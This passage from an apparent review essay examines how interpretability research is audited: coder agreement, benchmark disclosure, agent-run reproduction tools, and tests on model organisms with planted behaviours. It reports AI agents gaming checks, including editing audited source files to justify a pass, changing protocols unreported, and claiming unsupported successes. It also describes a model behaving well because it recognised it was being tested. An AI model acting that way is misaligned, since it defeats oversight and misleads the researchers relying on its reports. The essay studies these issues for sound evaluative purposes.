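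Raw agreement is the share of papers that got the same code from both coders. On dimension B that was 17 of the 30. But two people who assigned codes at random would sometimes agree too, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Here Pₒ is the raw agreement and Pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each coder uses each code. Lin and Liu do not report Pₑ, but for dimension B the other two numbers imply a value of about 0.42:

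(0.57 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) = 0.15 / 0.58 ≈ 0.26.

Chance alone would have got the coders to 0.42. They covered only about a quarter of the remaining distance to perfect agreement.

Krippendorff's alpha differs from kappa in that it pools both coders' codes and estimates chance agreement as how often two codes drawn from the pool would match. If the coders use each code about equally often, alpha and kappa are almost the same, as they are for dimensions A, C and D. If one coder is stricter than the other, kappa accounts for the difference in its estimate of chance agreement, while alpha counts it as further disagreement. On dimension B, the pooled chance agreement is about 0.50, which gives an alpha of (0.57 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.14.

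With a little arithmetic, the three numbers for dimension B reveal more. Neither coder found a dedicated section in any paper, so they used only two codes, "partial" and "none". With 30 papers and two codes, the published figures are possible only if all 13 disagreements went the same way. This table fits them:

| | Lenient coder: partial | Lenient coder: none |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict coder: partial** | 10 | 0 |
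| **Strict coder: none** | 13 | 7 |

The only other table that fits has the 10 and the 7 swapped. In either table, the strict coder never recorded a partial discussion where the lenient one recorded none. Lin and Liu report that the coders disagreed about whether informal remarks about limitations count as partial disclosure. They think the low agreement strengthens their case, because it suggests that papers don't state assumptions clearly enough for readers to find them. It could just as well mean that the rubric doesn't define "partial" clearly enough.

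The coders disagreed about seven papers on dimension D, which asks whether a paper substitutes validation for identification. When Lin and Liu used the milder code for each disagreement, 19 of the 30 papers got a full "yes", and when they used the harsher code, 26 did. The difference is seven, so every disagreement was about whether a paper deserved a full "yes". Under the milder rule, all six SAE papers and all three causal-abstraction papers got a "yes", but only two of the seven activation-patching papers did. Lin and Liu suggest that earlier research on misleading patching results has made researchers in that area more careful.

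Repeating the coding produced mixed results. One of the two authors recoded 20 of the papers and found substitution in 16, but matched the milder-rule codes on only 65% of them. A second coder recoded all 30 papers. Agreement with the milder-rule codes had a kappa of 0.25 on dimension D and 0.08 on dimension B, the latter barely better than chance. This coder used "partial" much more often.

### Judging a paper by its abstract

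The results for dimension B in the 30 papers have a serious problem because the coders worked from abstracts, while the dimension is about the main text. Abstracts have no sections, so the coders would probably have found no dedicated section of assumptions even if all 30 papers had one. Lin and Liu acknowledge using abstracts and defend this as a check on what readers see first, yet they call the absence of such sections their robust finding. Only the ten-paper audit, for which the coder searched the main texts, supports that finding.

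The limitation matters less for dimension A, which is about the abstract. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of claims with the evidence for them in the full text of 50 papers. They distinguished three levels of claim: that two things are correlated, that changing one changes the other, and that a particular output would have been different if an activation had been different. A probe can support only a claim of the first level, but a sentence like "the model encodes X" suggests the third. Of 185 claims, 53.5% had wording that a reader could take as stronger than the method allowed. The share was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere in the papers (52.9%), so limited space does not by itself explain the strong wording. The overall share drops to 47% if conventional phrases like "the circuit" don't count.

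Language models made those annotations, and people checked a sample. Seven models coded every claim, and their agreement (alpha) on the level of the claim was 0.56. The models may also share biases from similar training data. Joshi and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable. The result also doesn't show whether a paper states its assumptions, since authors can word an abstract strongly and still discuss their assumptions carefully later.

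Lin and Liu chose their ten papers deliberately, including several of the field's best-known ones, and do not claim that the counts represent interpretability research as a whole. This is acceptable for their argument, because a causal claim needs its assumptions no matter how many authors leave them out.

No paper currently meets the criterion "has a dedicated section of assumptions", so it cannot separate better papers from worse ones. This is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the rubric to audit individual papers. The codes that do distinguish papers are "partial" on dimension B and the three levels of dimension D, but the coders agreed least on those two dimensions.

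### A similar audit of agent benchmarks

Another small audit, also from May 2026, checked disclosure in a neighbouring field. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe two reports whose scores for the same model on the same coding benchmark differed by about ten points. They read for an afternoon and still could not tell which score to cite. They then scored the disclosure in twelve papers that introduce benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks test agents, meaning language models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, and the other four are older tests with fixed questions.

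Each paper got 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five fields:

- the identity of the benchmark, including its version and grader
- the harness, which is the software, tools and environment around the model
- the inference settings, such as how the model picks its words and how many attempts it gets
- the cost of running the test
- a breakdown of failures by type

The average score was 0.38 for the agent benchmarks and 0.66 for the older ones. None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models or fully specified the harness. Scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.88, so this rubric can rank papers, unlike the search for a dedicated section. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used the papers together with their code repositories, except for two papers where they relied on the abstract and the repository. They dropped one other paper because its abstract page did not contain enough to score.

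A single auditor did the scoring in one pass, and some of it is inconsistent. The written rule for inference settings requires the sampling method and the number of attempts per task. The paper on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, states both but got 0.5 because it does not name the software that ran one of the models. The paper on AgentBench, which covers eight environments, also omits this detail but got 1. For cost, SWE-bench got 0 for reporting only the computation used in training, while MBPP, a set of programming problems, got 1 for reporting the computation and emissions of training. A full mark for inference settings would raise SWE-bench's overall score from 0.20 to 0.30. Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect a second auditor might change two or three scores, and call an audit with several raters the natural next step.

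They propose having the test software record its settings automatically after every run. That would work for version numbers and costs but not for identification assumptions, because someone first has to think of what else could have produced the result.

### Engineering, boilerplate and the choice of variables

Some researchers see interpretability as engineering rather than causal science. Lin and Liu reply that their requirements apply only to papers that use causal vocabulary, and that other researchers can describe their results without it. But they count "circuit" as causal vocabulary, so few mechanistic papers could opt out without giving up one of the field's basic terms. Joshi and colleagues have a better answer for engineers, which is that a method that works on a test task may stop working on new data, and users who know its assumptions know what to check before they rely on it.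 Lin and Liu also respond to the complaint that a norm of stating assumptions is premature, saying that they prescribe no particular causal framework and only ask authors to write down what their interventions already require.

A more practical worry is that authors will paste the same paragraph into every paper. Lin and Liu want guidance for reviewers on how to tell substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones, and they supply templates for each method, which make both honest and empty disclosure easier. An auditor who only looks for the right heading would give a copied section full marks, and the paper would gain the false sense of rigour that Lan and colleagues warn about. The fourth requirement offers some protection, since it is harder to copy an explanation of what result in this particular experiment would count against the assumption.

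The LessWrong post *your causal variables are irreducibly subjective* points out that researchers have to choose their variables before they can argue about what causes what, and that this choice involves judgement. It urges them to share how they made the choice, and predicts that reproducing their labelling will matter more than rerunning their code. The five requirements don't cover this. Authors could list every assumption behind the claim that an "honesty" feature changes a model's answers without explaining how they decided which answers were honest.

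## Auditing by rerunning the code

An auditor who reads only a study's text has to trust its description of how the researchers ran the experiment. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) consider this a basic weakness of peer review. Reviewers who never open the code can tell whether a paper is coherent, but not whether the experiment happened as described. To address this, the team built MechEvalAgent, which uses AI agents to read a study's code, run it and fill in a checklist. In February 2026 they published a test of it on 30 pieces of interpretability research.

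A paper can misdescribe its code without any dishonesty. *SciCoQA* (2026) studies cases where the code does something different from what the paper describes, where the paper leaves out an important component of the code, and where the paper describes a step that the code lacks. Often this happens because one person writes the code and another writes the text, because someone simplifies a description for readability, or because someone changes the code and forgets to update the manuscript. The large bias term in the coset networks is an example of a component left out of the paper.

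Research by AI agents adds to the problem. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about MechEvalAgent, Tan (2025) argued that agents can already run interpretability experiments, and that the bottleneck is now reviewing and trusting the results. One agent claimed to have validated its circuit, but its validation code never ran the model and only checked whether each component was on the agent's starting list.

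### What MechEvalAgent does

MechEvalAgent needs the code and data, a walkthrough of the code, a report of the results, and a plan stating the goal, hypothesis and method. AI research agents can produce all of these as they work. For studies by human researchers, who rarely publish a plan, Bai and colleagues extracted the goal, claims and method from the paper. Unlike a plan written before the experiment, one extracted from the finished paper can't reveal that the researchers changed their goal or switched to a method that gave better results.

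The program runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and works through up to 23 yes-or-no items in five stages.

1. An agent compares the plan, code, saved results and report. It checks that the conclusions match the results, the code follows the plan, the effects are not trivially small, the authors justify their main choices, and the report gives some measure of uncertainty. If an AI agent did the research, four more items cover whether it followed its instructions.
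2. Another agent runs the code block by block. It looks for errors, for calculations that differ from their description, and for blocks that are redundant or irrelevant.
3. A replicating agent, which is the same model in a fresh session, repeats the experiment from the plan and code without seeing the original report. The checklist asks whether any steps were missing, whether the software still works and whether the results are stable.
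4. A separate verifying agent compares the new results with the original report. The numbers must agree within 5% and the conclusions must match. The verifier also looks for signs that the replicating agent used outside sources or its memory of published work.
5. A final agent tests whether the finding holds for another model and for new data, and whether any new method works on a similar task. It gets up to three attempts to find a suitable model or dataset, and one successful example is enough for a pass.

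Bai and colleagues withhold the report so that the replicating agent can't copy its conclusions or work backwards from them. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) provides some evidence that this risk is real. In one test, Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, received the original paper and a prompt that nudged them towards confirming its findings. Some tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the correct response was to say so. On these tasks, Claude Code's accuracy fell from 100% to 70% and Codex's from 90% to 60%. Accuracy over all tasks did not fall. Since the agents had both the paper and the nudge, it is unclear how much the paper alone would lower accuracy on the impossible tasks.

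The protection is weaker for human studies anyway, because the plan that Bai and colleagues extracted includes the paper's claims, so the replicating agent may know what it is supposed to find.

MechEvalAgent repeats the whole audit three times, and an item passes only if it passes every time. This makes the audit strict. Suppose a single run notices a certain fault 60% of the time and wrongly fails a sound item 5% of the time. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of them fails the item is

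1 − (1 − 0.60)³ ≈ 94% for the faulty item, and

1 − (1 − 0.05)³ ≈ 14% for the sound one.

A majority vote would catch the fault only 65% of the time, but it would wrongly fail the sound item less than 1% of the time. In practice the rules differ less than this, because three runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. On most test items, all three runs agreed more than 90% of the time.

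### The test on 30 research outputs

An AI research agent produced 20 of the 30 outputs. In ten, it tried to replicate a known result, such as the name circuit in GPT-2 small, and in the other ten it explored an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm. Only the remaining ten outputs were published human research, including a method for editing facts in a language model and a study of a chess-playing network.

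Three of the paper's own authors judged the outputs, with one judge for each. They used the same checklist and instructions as the agents, which included rerunning the code and testing whether the findings generalise.

| | AI replications | AI open questions | Published human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items that MechEvalAgent passed | 75.0% | 75.7% | 78.9% |
| Agreement with the judge | 86.4% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
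| Outputs that passed on reporting uncertainty | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Average time for a judge | 1.0 hour | 2.3 hours | 3.35 hours |
| Typical time for MechEvalAgent | Under 30 minutes | Under 30 minutes | About 1 hour |

If the times in the last row are for single runs, three runs on a human study take about as long as one judge takes, but they don't require an afternoon of an expert's time.

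The judges found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of them (77%) and reported another 51 that the judges had not. Bai and colleagues don't break these counts down by group, so we don't know whether MechEvalAgent did as well on human work.

The appendix also gives averages for the issues that only MechEvalAgent found, but these imply a total of about 137 across the 30 outputs, not 51. The averages may actually cover every issue that either side found, since that total is 138.

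Over 90% of the outputs failed at least one reproducibility item. A block of code that crashes counts as a failure, even though the AI agent often fixed the error in the next few blocks. Repeated code also counts. Neither problem means that the main result is wrong or can't be reproduced.

All the failures to generalise were in the human group. Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to human researchers writing demonstrations for one type of model, while the AI agent's tasks were not tied to one. The control experiment on the coset account showed that passing these items is weak evidence for an explanation.

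### Three of the findings

One of the AI replications concerned the name circuit. The research agent ran its circuit in isolation and divided the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's. A circuit that fully reproduced the behaviour would score 100%. This one scored −4.2%, so on average it slightly favoured the wrong name, yet the agent claimed strong support for the hypothesis in its report. The human judge noted only that the justification was insufficient, while MechEvalAgent cited the score. Bai and colleagues suspect that research agents sometimes repeat conclusions they remember from published work.

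In another replication, an AI agent repeated a study of how GPT-2 predicts acronyms. The original report evaluated the circuit with a correlation between logits, which it gave as 0.66. The agent got 0.72, which is 9% higher and outside the 5% tolerance, and the discrepancy appeared in all three runs. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention, while the agent followed the stated instructions and used the full dataset. The human judge had not noticed any problem.

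The undisclosed shortcut is a real fault, but the gap between the two numbers is not strong evidence of a fault. If each example contributes one pair of values, a correlation of 0.66 from 20 examples has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.85. An honest result from a small sample will often fail a fixed tolerance of 5%. Random seeds and logs would help an auditor see why two numbers differ, but researchers often don't release them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, reports that 83% of the systems release code but only 38% release seeds and execution traces.

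The last example is a published, human-written study of how to erase a concept from a language model. The paper reports an analysis with probes and a test of robustness to attacks, but MechEvalAgent found no code for either in the repository. The judge reported less specifically that some of the results had no implementation. The results may still be right, since the authors may not have uploaded everything, but nobody else can rerun these two important parts of the evaluation. An auditor should ask for the code before recording a verdict on them.

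Human notes were sometimes more specific than MechEvalAgent's. In a repository on how models track characters' beliefs, MechEvalAgent reported that a notebook would not run. The judge found that the file was missing its closing braces, which caused the failure.

### Reading the code and running it

Only the acronym case depended on a rerun, and even there a careful reader could have spotted the line that selects 20 examples. The −4.2% was already in the saved results, and the missing scripts were visible from the list of files. So part of the benefit comes from just opening the repository.

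Bai and colleagues tried to measure how much running the code adds. They tested one version of the evaluator that read only the final report and another that could read the whole repository but not run anything. Agreement with the judges fell to about 45% on average. Both versions failed far too many items.

This comparison probably exaggerates the value of running the code. An evaluator that can't run code can't reliably tell whether a block runs without error, and the checklist has no "cannot tell" option. If it marks every such item as a failure, it will disagree with the judges wherever the code works. Bai and colleagues also left out the coherence items when they tested the version that could read but not run the code, because the full system doesn't run anything for those items either. The low score is therefore weak evidence of how many contradictions between a paper and its code an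 auditor could find by reading both.

### How much the agreement means

An agreement of over 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because most items pass. MechEvalAgent passed about 76.5% of items on average. If the judges passed the same share, two raters who assigned verdicts at random would agree on

0.765² + 0.235² ≈ 64%

of items. The average agreement across the three groups was 82.5%, which would give a Cohen's kappa of (0.825 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or about 0.5. This is a rough estimate, since Bai and colleagues report no kappa. It is close to what Lin and Liu's two coders achieved on their better dimensions.

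Each output had only one judge, so we also don't know how often two human experts would agree. If they agree on about 80% of items, MechEvalAgent is as consistent with experts as they are with one another, but if they agree on 95%, it is much less consistent.

The judges had also helped write the paper that introduced the checklist. Their agreement with MechEvalAgent suggests that the program applies the items much as its developers do, but it doesn't show that the verdicts are correct. The judges also gave the program's explanations more than 4.7 out of 5 on every dimension, but they were rating their own tool and saw the output of only one of the three runs.

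Over a third of the 51 additional issues that humans "missed" may be about coding style. MechEvalAgent and the judges disagreed most about redundant code. They agreed on only 30–40% of outputs, leaving 18 to 21 in dispute. Usually MechEvalAgent failed a study for copying a block to run it on different inputs, and the judge did not mind. The estimate of over a third assumes that most of these disagreements are among the 51.

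A single fault can also cause several failures. In an example audit of the name-circuit replication, the −4.2% figure accounts for failures on three items: the conclusion doesn't match the results, the effect is too small, and the study doesn't justify its conclusion. All three verdicts are reasonable, but they reflect the same problem.

In some of the disagreements, one side was clearly right. A judge criticised the research agent for switching to a different model without justification, but the code switched only if the first model failed to load. In another study, the judge noticed, but MechEvalAgent missed, that the research agent had presented a neuron's score of +0.13 as if it covered the full task, when it came from translation alone.

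### Estimating what both sides missed

The overlap between the two sets of findings gives a rough idea of how many failures nobody found. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the judges' 87 failures, or 77%. If it found the same share of all the failures that exist, the total is

87 × 118 / 67 ≈ 153.

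The two sides found 87 + 118 − 67 = 138 different failures between them, which leaves about 15 that both missed.

This estimate is valid only if the two searches were independent and every reported failure was real, and both assumptions are doubtful. The judges and the program used the same checklist, and obvious faults are easy for both to find, so the overlap is larger than it would be by chance and the calculation underestimates the number of missed failures. False findings inflate the estimate. If 20 of the 51 additional issues were not real faults, the estimated total would drop to 87 × 98 / 67 ≈ 127, and the number that both sides missed would drop to about 9.

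The calculation also covers only the kinds of failure on the checklist. The checklist has no item for a null baseline, for example, so even a perfect score would not rule out the weakness in the coset study. Bai and colleagues mention that MechEvalAgent seemed to find more issues without a checklist, but they didn't test this systematically.

### Faults in the evaluator

In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the source files of the study it was auditing to justify a pass, though its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues responded with stricter prompts, restricted file access and version control to detect changes. They write that this nearly solved the problem. But when told to copy and rerun code exactly, the agent sometimes ran only selected functions or changed the copy without reporting it. An audit like this can't be relied on unless someone checks which code the agent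 ran.

When an item or the evidence was ambiguous, the agent also tended to choose the reading that allowed a pass. This is a good reason for requiring all three runs to pass, since one strict run can then overrule two lenient ones. But agreement with the judges was higher, at 89.4%, when Bai and colleagues used a majority vote, so the stricter rule may also produce more false alarms.

Yes-or-no items make these problems worse because research evidence is often mixed, and a small difference in interpretation can then reverse the verdict. Sometimes the agent had a definition but didn't follow it. Under the checklist, correcting an earlier error is not redundant, yet the agent occasionally failed a block as redundant while acknowledging in its explanation that the block fixed an error.

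*FactReview* (2026), a later system that also reruns code, has rules that would help with some of this. Its agent may repair code that fails to run, but each repair must address an observed failure and leave the model, data and evaluation unchanged. The agent gets at most three rounds of repairs, and the human reviewer receives a record of every changed file. FactReview also compares a new result with the variation that the paper reports, instead of using a fixed percentage. This is fairer to noisy experiments, but it works only if the paper reports that variation, and four of the ten human studies in MechEvalAgent's test failed the item on uncertainty.

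It is hard to know how far to trust any such evaluator. *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025), an early blog post on the project, listed how to evaluate the evaluators as an unsolved problem. The later comparison with three judges is a first step toward solving it.

### Code that runs but breaks the protocol

Even when the code runs and gives the reported numbers, it may not be the right experiment. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) examined this problem with ABE-Ralph, a system that guides an AI agent through reproducing a published machine-learning paper and audits the attempt. The papers were about well-known methods such as image classifiers and search models, not interpretability, and the faults found were the agent's, not the original researchers'. Those faults still matter here because anyone who audits with AI agents depends on the agents to run the right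 experiment.

ABE-Ralph starts from a contract, a structured file that lists the paper's claims, datasets, baselines, required components and expected results, and sets limits on time and computing power. The agent then follows eight steps, from reading the contract and finding the real dataset to running the experiment and writing a report. The contract is meant to stop the agent from taking shortcuts when something goes wrong. For example, if the experiment runs out of memory, the agent may process fewer images at a time, but it may not shrink the images from 256 × 256 pixels to 64 × 64.

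Three checks follow, and an attempt has to pass them all. The numerical check requires that

sign(m − b) = sign(m\* − b\*) and |m − m\*| / |m\*| ≤ ε.

Here m and b are the new scores for the paper's method and the baseline, m\* and b\* are the published scores, and ε is the tolerance. In the rerun, the method must therefore beat the baseline if it did so in the paper, and its score must be close to the published one. In the second check, a language model assesses whether the report supports the paper's claims. The third check is whether the code contains the required components.

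Yu and colleagues ran 30 reproductions in 12 areas of machine learning. They report that 93% ran robustly, but only 13 of the 30 had none of the faults they were looking for. The other 17 had 33 faults in total.

| Fault | Runs affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did not finish the experiment | 16 | An object detector had no results on a main benchmark |
| The agent changed the protocol without permission | 6 | It trained a search model without the difficult examples that the method depends on |
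| The agent left out or replaced a core part of the experiment | 5 | It queued the baselines but never ran them |
| The small scale reversed the conclusion | 4 | An image model without its usual pretraining lost to older networks |
| The agent saved results under the wrong name | 2 | It wrote "acc" instead of "accuracy" |

The worst case involved PPO, a method for training agents by trial and error. All nine runs on tasks with continuous movement crashed. The report still claimed success on continuous control, based on a simple task in which the agent can only push a cart left or right. Rerunning the code would presumably have reproduced the score on the simple task without exposing the false claim. An auditor has to compare the experiment with the claim to notice the problem.

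These counts are less reliable than they look. ABE-Ralph assigns fault types by searching for phrases, such as "from scratch" as a sign of an unauthorised change. An honest report could contain the same phrases, and Yu and colleagues don't describe having people check the labels. The paper also gives two different accounts of one case. In the main text, an agent replaced a text generator with a lookup of exact matches, but in the appendix, the generator answered from memory when its search failed.

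A clean verdict means only that the attempt followed its contract, which can be lenient. GPT-4.1 wrote the contract for DPR, a search model, and allowed smaller batches and fewer training rounds than in the original study. The DPR attempt counted as clean. Stating such compromises in advance is much better than hiding them, but the result is still a reduced version of the experiment.

Yu and colleagues also tried to find out which check matters most. Removing the language model's review lowered the average score of 44.2 by 5.5 points, while removing the code check lowered it by 1.6 and removing the numerical check by 0.7. They conclude that comparing numbers is a weak safeguard against shortcuts. However, they removed each check by deleting instructions from the agent's prompts, and the score measures the overall quality of a reproduction, so the experiment doesn't show how many faults each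 check catches.

The description of the numerical check is also inconsistent. The formula compares the new scores with the published ones, but the pseudocode in the appendix only checks that the results file has entries for the right datasets and method, so it would pass any numbers. Finding out which version ABE-Ralph uses requires reading its code.

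## The case for judging results or waiting

Written guidelines, stated assumptions and reruns all concern how researchers carried out a study. Some critics would instead ask whether the method is good at finding or fixing things in models. The details of each paper may matter less when the method works, and even a flawless paper about a method that doesn't work has limited value. Other critics accept standards in principle but think it is too early for them, or expect them to become forms that authors fill in without changing anything.

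### Judging a method by what it can do

In 2023, Casper called on interpretability researchers to adopt the rigour of engineering, as Lan and colleagues note. The most detailed recent case for judging by results is *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a late 2025 post from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. In it, the team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on *proxy tasks*, objective tests that stand in for the real goal. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the team that it had come closer to that goal.

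The team came to this view partly through its own experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged its progress by how accurately they could reconstruct a model's activations from a few features. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a lower error would make possible. The team learned much more by trying to use SAEs. It had predicted that a probe built on a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. SAEs also worked poorly when researchers used them to make a model forget something.

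This is a problem for anyone who wants to audit conduct. A 2024 SAE paper could have reported its reconstruction error honestly, released its code and claimed only a lower error. It would probably have passed every audit described so far, and readers would still not have known whether SAEs were worth using.

The team's example of a success is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before the release, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Anthropic subtracted a vector associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025) used the same case in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue that simple methods can do better than complex ones.

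Even this result needs some interpretation. Subtracting any vector might disrupt the model generally, so the rise to 8% supports the explanation about test awareness only if subtracting an unrelated vector of the same size has less effect. An auditor would look for this comparison, called a null baseline. In a similar reply to people who would judge only by results, Lan and colleagues argue that someone still has to define what counts as steering well.

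The two approaches overlap in other ways too. Google DeepMind advises researchers to try prompting, probes and other simple methods first, and to design new ones only when those fail. An auditor could easily make this a criterion by asking whether the authors compared their method with a simple one.

Some researchers think judging by results would lead the field in the wrong direction. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which defends the goal of full understanding, compares a fix that works for unknown reasons to repairing software by changing settings until the problem disappears. Such a fix may fail later without warning, and future AI systems will probably differ a lot from today's. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that interpretability research has to compete with methods that need fewer resources and never look inside the model. If benchmarks decide the competition,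 the research that scores well will survive, whether or not it improved anyone's understanding. A commenter on the original post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their work would be good for.

These are good reasons not to judge basic research only by its immediate uses. But the research still needs some kind of test, and *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* itself proposes measuring how well a circuit or a description of a feature can replace the original parts of a model.

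### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct explanation of an ordinary trained language model, so researchers build models whose correct explanation they know. Tracr turns a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. A method for finding circuits should then recover the program. InterpBench provides 86 partly synthetic transformers with known circuits. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, sets standard tasks for finding circuits and for finding the variables of a causal explanation, and keeps some of its test data private so researchers can't tune their methods to it.

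Lan and colleagues want researchers to show that a method recovers the known mechanism, where one exists, before applying it to a model that nobody understands. This is a sensible minimum. But a compiled model is not trained on data, and its mechanism may be tidier than anything training produces.

*Auditing games* test whether a tool is useful to an investigator, who may be a person or an AI agent. Researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and then measure how much better the investigator does with the tool than without it. The audit here is of the model, not of a published study. Researchers call these models *model organisms*, after the animals that biologists study in place of humans.

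Tools have done well in these games. In one from 2025, SAE features helped teams work out that a model's hidden objective was to get high scores from the system that rated its answers. It is unclear whether this success carries over to behaviour that nobody planted.

### One behaviour, seven ways to plant it

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model further on it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (July 2026) tested whether this makes the behaviour unrealistically easy to find. They trained 61 models from two small language models with about a billion parameters each. The planted behaviours were harmless. Some models treated eight false claims about baking cakes as true, some favoured Italian dishes whenever food came up, and some mentioned submarines whenever the topic was military.

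The team planted each behaviour in seven ways. Six were the usual kind of extra training, using example conversations, documents with the behaviour woven into them, or pairs of answers with one marked as better. The team used each type of material both alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated text. For the seventh, it altered some of the answer pairs from the original training of OLMo 2, an open model, and repeated that stage of training, which is closer to how a model might pick up an unwanted habit by accident.

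A model that shows its behaviour more often is easier to catch, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until the seven versions showed it about equally often. With one exception, the rates were within six percentage points of the seventh version's. The team also left the document-trained submarine models out of the main results, because an AI investigator could partly work out the answer just by reading the outputs of the OLMo versions.

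They then tried four tools, including the *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator that did not know the planted behaviour guessed it from the oracle's answers. The table also includes models that learned the behaviour by imitating the outputs of one of the trained models.

| How the model acquired the behaviour | Average accuracy with the oracle |
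|---|---|
| Any of the seven kinds of training | 41.1% |
| Only the altered original training data | 10.8% |
| Imitating any of the trained models | 16.3% |
| Imitating a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Imitating a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Imitating a model trained on answer pairs | 5.6% |

So the same tool can look moderately useful or nearly useless, depending on how the researchers built the test. No simple rule predicted which version would be hardest, because the order changed with the behaviour, the tool and the underlying model. Mixing in unrelated text substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four, although earlier research had found that it reliably makes a planted behaviour harder to detect.

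Luck during training probably doesn't explain these differences. When the team trained the cake models again with the data in a different order, the results barely changed. But they retrained only the cake models, and the tools rarely found the cake facts anyway.

The strongest results generally required comparing the model with a version that lacked the behaviour, which someone investigating a real model often doesn't have. But these were tiny models with trivial habits, and altering one stage of training only roughly imitates how serious problems arise. The study is stronger evidence that scores from a single kind of model organism are unreliable than evidence of how well the tools would work on a large model.

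Szablewski and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include several ways of planting each behaviour, match the versions for strength and report how strong the behaviour is. So people who want to judge methods by results need guidelines too. Without them, they can't tell whether a method did well because it is good or because the test was easy.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested tools on oddities that occur in ordinary use, in *Would This Change Your Answer?* In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, it claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. The parameter names had misled the model, which made the mistake only once in 30 attempts after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

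The team built a system called CHIVE that finds such cases automatically, mostly in real conversations with chatbots. For each case, an AI agent makes about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. Some of these edits become claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs". A claim counts as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved it by at most 15. The team left out edits with effects in between.

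Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, estimated the probability that each claim was true. It always saw the conversation, and in some runs it could also query one tool up to five times. The tools were activation oracles, SAEs and a *natural-language autoencoder*, which describes an activation in words. None of them could change the model or the prompt.

The score in the next table is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. The results cover 1,294 claims about Gemma.

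| Predictor | No tool | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same for a second, smaller target model. It also held when the number of queries changed and after another AI model spent a night trying to find better prompts and settings. Karvonen and colleagues had reason to hope for a better outcome, since Karvonen was lead author of the paper that introduced activation oracles and the three co-authors had helped to develop the natural-language autoencoder.

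The tools did influence the predictor's answers. The natural-language autoencoder, for example, made Opus more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. This raised its accuracy on false claims from 74% to 81% but lowered it on true ones from 73% to 63%. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. In a sample of 479 true claims, the descriptions Opus requested stated the causal link for only three.

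Sometimes a description was misleading. A user asked Gemma what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video platform, and Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, the only place the name appeared in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about examples of famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had leaned towards the right answer.

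The team also re-examined four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses. For every behaviour, both models named the published cause in their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The tool may still have been useful as confirmation, but a report that a tool "discovered" something is more convincing if the authors also show what an investigator would have guessed without it.

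Three features of the study limit how far the negative result generalizes. The team kept only behaviours with a clear cause that someone can test by editing the prompt, although the result was the same without this filter. People most need interpretability tools for questions that no such test can settle. The team also had to exclude steering and activation patching, because a predictor that could intervene on the model would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Finally, the claims were about which part of a prompt matters, not about the computation inside the model, so a correct account of a circuit might not help.

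### From a method to a particular study

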